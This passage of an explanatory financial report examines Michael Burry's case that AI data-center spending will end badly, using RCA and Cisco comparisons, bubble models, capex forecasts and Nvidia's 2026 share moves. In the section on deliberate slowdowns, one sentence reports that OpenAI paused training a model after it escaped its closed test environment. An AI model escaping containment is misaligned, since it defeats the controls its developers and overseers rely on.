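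Shareholders can also lose their portion of the growth when a company issues new shares. In 1930 RCA arranged to double its common shares and give all the new ones to General Electric and Westinghouse, as Time's *Business* reported. In return, RCA got businesses the two companies owned. Someone who had held 1% of RCA now held 0.5% of a bigger company, and RCA's profit had to double to keep earnings per share unchanged.

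The boom did not necessarily leave the country worse off. Morck, an economist at the University of Alberta, argues that stock markets prone to bubbles may help to fund innovation "despite ultimately low returns to the hindmost investors", the people Burry is warning.

### What economists have found

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, try to explain these booms without assuming that anyone is foolish. In their mathematical model, a few companies try out a new technology, and nobody knows how productive it will turn out to be. Investors learn by watching. Good news has two effects:

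1. It raises the profits that investors expect, which pushes the shares up.
2. It makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. A disappointment would then hurt everything investors own at once, so they demand a higher return for the risk, which pushes the shares down.

The first effect is stronger early on and the second later, so the shares rise and then fall even though the technology succeeds. The paper compares this pattern with American railroad shares before the Civil War and internet shares from 1992 to 2005, and finds that both broadly fit. Nasdaq shares, for example, became twice as sensitive to market-wide movements between 1997 and 2002, as the model predicts.

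Pástor and Veronesi's earlier papers have a simpler explanation of why shares in a new technology cost so much. A standard formula values a share as

price = yearly dividend ÷ (return investors require − growth rate of the dividend).

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) works through an example with a $1 dividend and a required return of 10%. If investors are sure that the dividend will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If they think growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $11.11 at 1% growth and $100 at 9%, which averages $55.56. Uncertainty raises the share's value because 9% growth would add much more to the $20 price than 1% growth would take away. If growth then turns out to be the expected 5%, the price falls by 64%, back to $20.

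This is close to Burry's argument, except that nobody in the example made a mistake. So a crash doesn't by itself prove that buyers were irrational.

The 2009 model has a serious problem, though. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran it with the original code and found that, under its standard settings, the share price rises and falls only if the economy must decide on a single date fixed in advance whether to adopt the technology. If companies can adopt it whenever they like, the risk builds up gradually and the shares keep rising. In the model, prices fall while profits are still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready found that dotcom profits fell along with prices. For shares in AI funds, both profits and prices rose until December 2025, when their data end. They conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, this mechanism is unlikely to be the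 reason.

Their evidence points to a more ordinary danger, which is that profits fall. RCA's history does too.

In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, Nicholas (2008) studied how the stock market valued companies' patentable inventions between 1910 and 1939. He found that investors in the 1920s were responding to the real quality of those inventions, and that the 1929 crash didn't make the market value inventions much less relative to factories and machines. Companies kept collecting influential patents in the 1930s, yet for most of that decade shares in high-technology companies did not do significantly better than shares in low-technology ones. This supports Burry's general point better than RCA does because it covers many companies, but the result is much milder. Owners of high-technology shares got no extra reward for picking the right industries, while RCA's shares lost 98%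 of their value.

Goldfarb and Kirsch asked why some inventions lead to bubbles and others don't. They studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. Goldfarb and Kirsch name four things that make a bubble more likely:

- nobody knows which businesses will profit from the invention;
- investors can buy shares in companies that depend on it;
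- there is a good story about it that many people believe;
- a lot of inexperienced investors are in the market.

In the early 1920s, department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, and RCA broadcast to sell radio sets. Nobody knew whether the profits would come from programs, sets or transmitters.

In 1882, a bubble formed in London, where small investors could easily buy shares in electric lighting companies. Cleveland, where the same lighting system came from, had no bubble. Wealthy local businessmen owned the shares there and rarely traded them. So the danger of a bubble comes partly from the stock market, not just from the technology.

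AI looks risky on this list. It isn't clear whether chipmakers, cloud companies or AI developers will keep the profits, Nvidia gets more than 90% of its revenue from data centers, and anyone with a phone can buy its shares. But Goldfarb and Kirsch say only that these conditions make a bubble more likely.

### RCA, Cisco and Nvidia

Burry has compared Nvidia with Cisco more often than with RCA. Cisco sold the equipment that directs internet traffic, and in 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world, worth about $560 billion, as Rogelberg notes. Its shares peaked above $80 that March and took more than two decades to return to that price.

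| | RCA, 1929 | Cisco, 2000 | Nvidia, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price relative to yearly earnings per share | 36 times those of 1928, 73 times those of 1929 | About 200 times expected earnings | Under 40 times expected earnings |
| Growth | Earnings per share halved in 1929 | Sales up by more than half, then a loss in 2001 | Data center sales doubled in a year |
| Main customers | Households | Telecom companies and other businesses | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and AI developers |
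| Who borrowed | People buying the shares | Telecom companies laying cable | Companies building data centers |

The ratios for Cisco and Nvidia come from Dubach. Those for RCA divide its peak price by its earnings per share, which were $3.20 in 1928 (adjusted for the split) and $1.58 in 1929.

Nvidia's customers are much more like Cisco's than RCA's. Families bought radios in 1929 to listen to them, but the telecom companies of the late 1990s were building for traffic they expected later, based on forecasts that internet use would double every 100 days. Dubach notes that less than 5% of American fiber-optic capacity was in operation in the early 2000s. When the telecom companies stopped building, they stopped buying from Cisco, even though the internet kept growing. In 2001 Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of parts it couldn't sell.

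So far, AI data centers don't have that problem. Customers in 2026 were renting even six-year-old chips, while most of the fiber had never carried any traffic. But a glut would probably do more damage to chip owners than it did to fiber owners, because unused fiber can stay usable in the ground for years, while an unused GPU becomes less competitive every year.

The most common objection to both comparisons is that Nvidia is far cheaper relative to its profit than Cisco was, which is true. An investor who pays 40 times a company's profit needs much less to go right than one who pays 200 times.

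Profits are unusually high at the top of a boom, however, so a share can look cheap just before they fall. For example, at its peak in September 1929, RCA's share price was 36 times its 1928 earnings. That is a little under Dubach's figure for Nvidia, though the two aren't exactly comparable because his uses expected profits. RCA's earnings halved in 1929, so the same price was 73 times that year's earnings. In 1930 RCA earned 2 cents a share, and the peak price was more than 5,000 times that.

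For Nvidia's ratio to go from 40 to Cisco's 200 at the same share price, its profit would have to fall by 80%. Profit can fall much faster than sales. Out of every $100 of revenue, Nvidia keeps about $67 as operating profit and spends $33. If competition forced it to cut prices by a third and it sold just as many chips, it would take in $67, still spend $33, and make $34, about half as much as before. If it also sold fewer chips, profit would fall further.

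A low ratio therefore protects investors only if the profits last. RCA's earnings were already falling in the year its shares peaked, whereas Nvidia's have kept growing strongly since Burry first made the comparison. This difference counts against his argument for now.

### What the comparison can't show

RCA fell during the worst depression in American history. Pástor and Veronesi quote an estimate that American share prices overall, adjusted for inflation, fell 80% in the three years after the 1929 peak. RCA fell much further, but its shareholders would have lost most of their money in almost any company. Similarly, Cisco fell more than 80% while the whole Nasdaq index lost 77%.

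The Justice Department also brought an antitrust case against RCA and its owners in 1930, and a court ordered General Electric to give up its RCA shares in 1932. The first batch of 4.8 million shares was worth $26 million by then, according to the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1932). At the peak price, it would have been worth over $550 million. The Depression, the lawsuit and the high starting price all hurt RCA's shareholders at about the same time, and we can't tell from one company's history how much each mattered.

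The bigger problem is that Burry chose RCA because he knew how it ended. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying what champion racehorses eat. Knowing that most winners ate oats is useless until you check whether the losers did too. Someone arguing the opposite could choose the telephone. Shares in the main Bell company cost $145 in October 1881, doubled by March 1883, lost half their value by the summer of 1884, and recovered to between $200 and $230 by the end of the decade. Those who bought at the peak were still behind, but by far less than 98%, and those who bought in 1881 were well ahead.

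Other inventions, such as the laser and polyester, had no boom and bust. Estimating how likely Nvidia is to follow RCA would require counting all these cases and knowing which ones Nvidia most resembles.

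## What could end the spending, and what would follow

Burry never said what he meant by "end". Spending on AI data centers could stop growing, fall to the level needed to replace worn-out equipment, or collapse below that. Nvidia's shareholders could lose heavily even if spending only stopped growing, while Amazon's might welcome that.

### What it costs to stand still

A company whose servers last L years has to replace 1/L of them every year to keep its fleet the same size. The table shows the yearly replacement cost for a hypothetical company that owns $1.2 trillion of servers with evenly spread ages.

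| How long the servers last | Yearly replacement bill ($bn) |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 200 |
| 5 years | 240 |
| 4 years | 300 |
| 3 years | 400 |

The real bill would be somewhat lower, because a new server usually does more work per dollar than the one it replaces. But a shorter server life always raises the bill, and the company has to pay it for as long as it stays in the business.

This complicates Burry's bet against Nvidia. If he is right that AI chips last only two or three years, their owners are much worse off than their accounts suggest, but Nvidia can expect far more repeat business. On these numbers, Nvidia's sales to the company would bottom out at $400 billion a year instead of $200 billion. So a short chip life is bad for Amazon and Meta but, unless they shrink their fleets in response, fairly good for Nvidia.

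A company can also reach the replacement level without cutting its spending. If it spends $100 billion a year on servers that last six years, its fleet grows until the servers in it have cost $600 billion. From the seventh year on, every purchase only replaces servers that have worn out. With three-year servers, the fleet stops growing at $300 billion. Spending that levels off therefore becomes replacement spending after a few years, without any fall in the chipmaker's sales.

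In a collapse, companies don't even replace what wears out. They make do with what they have or let the fleet shrink, as the telecom companies did with their networks after 2000.

### The plans for 2027

None of the big buyers plans to stop. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon told analysts in October that it would "spend meaningfully more in 2027", and Alphabet expected its capex to "increase significantly". Much of this spending is already under contract, since five of the companies have promised more than $3 trillion in future rent and purchases.

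The executives say that spending too little is the bigger risk. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made that argument to analysts in July 2024, and Jassy now calls AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity". The reasoning is sound for one company alone. A company that builds too much has spare servers for a year or two until it grows into them, whereas if it builds too little, its customers sign long contracts with a rival. But when every company reasons this way, together they can easily build too much, and growing into the spare servers then takes much longer.

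On 6 October, Burry wrote that Big Tech chief executives were spending "wildly" because they assumed "they will be granted an oligopoly" (a market with only a few sellers) too big to fail, according to Stocktwits' *Michael Burry Says Big Tech CEOs Are Betting*. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that the companies have "no hypergrowth ideas left" to show investors.

If Pichai is right, spending will slow when customers stop coming. If Burry is right, it will slow when executives begin to doubt that they'll be protected. If Zitron is right, executives will keep spending for as long as investors let them. Neither Burry nor Zitron has published evidence of what the executives privately think. Customers are still coming. *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026) reports that revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose 39% in the third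 quarter, to $46 billion, and that Microsoft's Azure grew 48%.

*Michael Burry Warns AI Capex Boom Could Collapse Like 2008 Housing Market* (Scott, 2026) includes three of the forecasts that institutions have published, and Fitzgerald adds his own.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | May 2026 | American hyperscalers' capex could reach $1 trillion in 2027 | AI demand, dearer components, more capacity |
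| Bank of America | By early August 2026 | $800–900 billion in 2026, over $1 trillion in 2027 | The spending plans in the companies' summer results |
| Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo | By early August 2026 | About 3% of American GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029 | Cloud companies only; he treats weak AI demand as the main risk |
| Fitzgerald | October 2026 | $1 trillion for the four largest companies in 2027 | No serious "pacing" of AI |

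None of them names a year for the peak, though Slok comes closest. On his figures, rapid growth would end in 2027, because spending would then stay at 3% of GDP and grow only as fast as the economy. Spending would stay near its record for at least two more years, which would be a very mild ending in Burry's terms.

Even Fitzgerald's forecast implies a slowdown. Spending would grow 37%, from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, which is less than half the 84% rate of the third quarter. Yet Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in its next financial year. If the hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia rise in line with their capex, its other customers will have to more than double theirs for Nvidia to meet that forecast. That's possible at their recent pace, but many of them depend on borrowing.

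### Investors could refuse to pay

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they take in, so they need savings or outside funding to keep building at this pace. Borrowing is getting more expensive. On 4 December the American government was paying 5.02% to borrow for ten years, and traders saw a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

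This probably won't stop the strongest companies. One extra percentage point of interest on the $305 billion of bonds that the hyperscalers are issuing this year would cost them about $3 billion a year, a tiny fraction of their capex. It matters far more to Oracle and the neoclouds. Oracle's shares fell that day to their lowest in more than three years, and Oracle plans to raise some of its money by selling shares. A company that wants $10 billion has to issue 50 million shares at $200 each, but 100 million at $100, which dilutes its existing owners more. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, fell 12%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

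Around the end of September, Burry wrote that stock markets should "tank hard" to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from selling shares to the public, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). Data center spending is vulnerable to a loss of that funding, because cloud companies are building partly in response to the two developers' promises to buy computing power.

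Anthropic's public offering did not go as Burry had hoped. The company went public in November at $83 a share, in the same week that the S&P 500 fell to more than 10% below its October record. Its shares reached $115 on their first day and were at $91.88 on 27 November, according to Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). Anthropic's ability to sell shares that week shows that it still has willing investors. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027, which will be a harder test of investor demand if its revenue stays flat.

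Flat revenue is the most likely reason for investors to lose patience. After The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its quarterly target, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day of trading in Tokyo. If OpenAI can't raise enough money, it can't pay for all the servers it has agreed to rent. Its cloud suppliers then have spare capacity and order fewer chips.

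Zitron says that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the new demand for AI computing. If so, the strong growth at Amazon and Microsoft is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it is money that investors gave to the two developers. But Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion last quarter, so investors could reasonably pull back from OpenAI without pulling back from the whole industry.

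### Power, chips and buildings could run short

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centers worldwide will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. It names slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. It finds that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support, so not all will be built.

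The IEA's projection can be turned into a rough spending figure.

1. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, or 386 terawatt-hours a year. Spread over every hour of the year, that is 44 gigawatts.
2. Data centers rarely draw their full rated power. If they average 70% of it, the world needs about 63 gigawatts of new AI capacity by 2030.
3. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that costs $3.15 trillion, or $630 billion a year for five years.

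Four American companies already plan to spend more than that in 2026 alone, and forecasters expect their spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Some of the difference arises because the companies also buy warehouses, robots and replacement servers, and the price of a gigawatt may be rising. Still, the IEA's electricity forecast and Wall Street's spending forecast are hard to reconcile for long. Either data centers will use much more power than the IEA expects, or spending will have to level off before 2030.

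A shortage is more likely to delay spending than to end it. Late deliveries led Microsoft to lower its spending plan for 2026 but did not reduce the capacity it wanted. Shortages can also increase spending, since companies pay more for the parts they can get. S&P lists higher component prices among its reasons for expecting $1 trillion in spending, so some of the growth comes from higher prices. Spending could therefore keep rising for a while after growth in computing power has slowed.

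### Efficiency, or a deliberate slowdown

The amount of computing customers need equals the work they want done divided by the work each unit of computing can do. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. With a tenfold gain, Meta would need as much computing as before if people used Muse ten times as much, and half as much if they used it five times as much.

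So far, use has grown faster than efficiency. AI developers cut their prices during 2026, but data centers stayed full. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed a similar effect in nineteenth-century Britain, where better steam engines led people to burn more coal because coal power became worth using for more jobs. With AI, the pattern will last only while lower prices keep creating new uses. Once customers have about as much AI as they want, companies that ordered servers two years ahead would have too many.

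Developers or governments could also slow AI down on purpose, which is what Fitzgerald means by "pacing". TechSpot mentions reports that OpenAI paused training one of its latest models after the model escaped its closed test environment. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

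A wait that long would barely affect data centers that take years to build. A long halt to training would be much more serious, because most of Anthropic's demand for computing comes from training. No government has ordered one, and Amodei opposes a general pause. For now, a long halt is the least likely of the possible causes, though it could affect spending quickly.

### When a company stops buying

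Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers on the first day of each year for five years, then stops buying, and depreciates each purchase evenly over six years.

| Year | Spent on servers ($bn) | Supplier's sales to the company ($bn) | Depreciation ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |

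When the buyer stops spending, its cash outflow and the supplier's sales end at once, but the buyer's depreciation continues. By then the buyer has charged half of the $500 billion against profit, and it charges the other $250 billion over the next five years.

If the company's business also brings in $110 billion of cash a year, free cash flow jumps from $10 billion in year five to $110 billion in year six, while profit stays at $26.7 billion. This is why stopping could look attractive to a hyperscaler's shareholders. The gain is temporary because the servers from year one, a fifth of the fleet, wear out at the end of year six. From then on, the company has to start buying again or accept a shrinking business.

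All this assumes that the servers keep earning money, but a company is more likely to stop spending because they don't. If it then expects the remaining servers to bring in less than the $250 billion they are valued at on its books, it has to write them down to what they would sell for. If that is $150 billion, it would report a $100 billion loss at once, although it spent the cash years earlier.

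### Who would be hurt, and when

Shareholders would lose first, because share prices move on expectations. Investors wouldn't wait for Amazon to cut an order before selling Nvidia.

Suppliers would lose sales next. Nvidia's sales would fall within a quarter or two, depending on how many orders its customers could cancel, and it has promised its own suppliers $390 billion. The companies that make memory and chipmaking machines would also lose sales, as would Caterpillar, which sells generators for data centers. Construction firms would finish the buildings under way and then have few new ones to start.

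Neoclouds and developers without a strong tenant would get into trouble when they next had to borrow or renew a contract, probably within a year or two. Their losses would pass to private credit funds and life insurers, and outsiders might not learn of the damage for some time.

The hyperscalers would suffer longest but are least likely to fail. They would have years of depreciation ahead of them and would have to start paying for data centers they had agreed to rent but no longer needed. If a slump came in 2027, for example, Meta would begin paying rent in Louisiana two years into it.

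The wider economy would suffer as well, and Slok's charts, which Burry shared in August, indicate how much. Cloud companies' capex rose from 0.3% of American GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and Slok expects it to reach about 3%. Telecom spending peaked at 1.2% in 2000, and its fall led to a mild recession. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, during a very severe recession. Slok estimates that AI capex is adding about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year and could shrink just as fast.

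A fall of 0.85 points a year would be a little slower than the housing bust, which took away about 1.1 points a year. The comparison probably overstates the danger in two respects. Builders put up American houses largely with American labor, but Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so part of the lost spending would fall on foreign producers. Families also don't owe the debt on AI data centers the way they owed their mortgages. But many American households own technology shares, directly or through their pensions, and they would spend less if those shares crashed.

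### What share prices did after the February posts

Burry first posted on a Saturday, so the fairest starting point is the market close on Friday 20 February. Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 2/20/2026* (2026) gives the index levels for that day, and Xinhua gives those for 4 December.

| Index | 20 February 2026 | 4 December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6,909.51 | 7,297.07 | +5.6% |
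| Nasdaq composite | 22,886.07 | 24,186.78 | +5.7% |
| Dow Jones | 49,625.97 | 50,760.79 | +2.3% |

Stocks swung widely in the autumn despite these small gains. The S&P 500 set a record in October, but by 20 November it had fallen back almost exactly to its 20 February level. It rose 5.6% the following week. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008 as that week ended, and described investors as split over AI's costs, borrowing and returns.

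Nvidia's shares did worse, falling 34%. They were at $189.67 just before the close on 20 February, according to Motley Fool's Nvidia price page, and closed at about $125.50 on 20 November.

A good part of this fall had a cause other than Burry's argument. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, according to Mills (2026) in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*, published by the news site Axios. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) ties the resignation to a personal relationship that had raised security concerns. The shares fell 13% at the start of trading that day before recovering some of the loss, according to CNA's *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026).

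Eleven days later, on 23 November, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang and said it was confident his return posed no national security risk (Global Times, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect*, 2026). The shares rose 31.48% that day, to $165.05, their biggest one-day gain since 2003. Investors had learned nothing new about data centers that day, so the size of the jump shows how much of the earlier fall had been about Huang.

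Other parts of Nvidia's decline are closer to Burry's concerns. On 20 November the media reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting. On 4 December the shares fell another 7.81% after a report that the company would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The bad news about OpenAI came the same day, and senators had questioned Huang the day before about Nvidia chips that ended up in China, so nobody can neatly divide the fall among these causes.

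### Burry's record

Burry's great success was his bet against the mortgage market, where he was right about both the collapse and its cause. In June 2021 he also warned of the "mother of all crashes" in speculative investments, and technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell heavily in 2022.

His best-known miss is a one-word post, "Sell," from the end of January 2023, when the S&P 500 was at about 4,077. Two months later he wrote that he had been wrong, and by the time of his data center posts the index had risen almost 70%.

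In February 2026, Burry listed his past calls in response to people who mocked his timing. The list has the same weakness as the comparison with RCA, because he chose the entries after he knew how they had turned out. Measuring his accuracy would require every forecast he has made, with a date and a clear test for each, and many of his warnings lack both.

His warnings in 2026 also had a mixed record. Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns AI stocks may be nearing a painful turn* covers those from early summer. After Samsung and SK Hynix announced a huge chipmaking site in Korea, he said, "I see that as the beginning of the end." Around the start of July he wrote, "The end is nigh," and disclosed that he had bet against the memory maker Micron at $1,051.87 a share. An index of chip shares fell 6.3% on 1 July and 5.5% on 2 July. Three months later, though, the S&P 500 was at a record high, and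 the big companies had just spent more on capex than in any previous quarter.

By August, Burry had bets against Nvidia, Palantir, Caterpillar, Oracle, the neocloud Nebius and others, and he had exchanged some of his Nvidia put options for ones expiring in 2027. He changed course in November.

- On 20 November he sold three quarters of his Nvidia puts, all his puts on a fund of chip shares and half of those on the Nasdaq 100, as 财联社 reports. He also bought a few call options on Nvidia, which gain value when the shares rise, to protect himself against a rebound.
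- On 23 November, after Nvidia brought Huang back, he called the company "weaker, more craven than even I thought" and urged the authorities to go on investigating it.
- On 25 November he said that he had sold the rest of his Nasdaq puts, two weeks after he had doubled down on falling technology shares, according to The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry* (2026).

Burry sold most of his Nvidia puts one trading day before a 31% jump. The timing was superb but must have been partly luck, because he couldn't have predicted from his case against data centers that the board was about to reinstate Huang. 金融界 reports that gains on put options supplied a good part of the cash he now holds, which is about a quarter of his portfolio. It also reports that his remaining puts are on Palantir and the insurer MetLife.

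### Why the date matters

An investor who is right about a bubble can still lose money by betting against it too early. Burry's fund paid premiums on its mortgage bet for years before the bet made money. Put options carry the same risk because they expire. The Nvidia puts he described early in the year let him sell the stock at $110. Even at its close on 20 November, Nvidia was about $15 above that price, so his profit depended on selling the options while investors were frightened.

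The companies, by contrast, could lose sales by stopping too early. If Amazon had taken Burry's advice in February and stopped expanding, it would have saved a great deal of cash, but it would have had much less capacity to sell in a year when its cloud revenue grew by 39%. Acting on a warning that comes two or three years early is expensive, even if the warning turns out to be correct.

Burry seems to know that he can't say when the spending will end. He wrote in the summer that the AI story might "die a death by a thousand cuts", and that he had seen only a few dozen so far. On 25 November, 第一财经's *Michael Burry清仓纳指100看跌头寸 拟待英伟达接近200美元时再次做空* (2026), a Chinese business news report, quoted his plan to wait until investors are cheerful and Nvidia's shares are near $200 before betting against the company again. The plan doesn't predict when companies will stop building.
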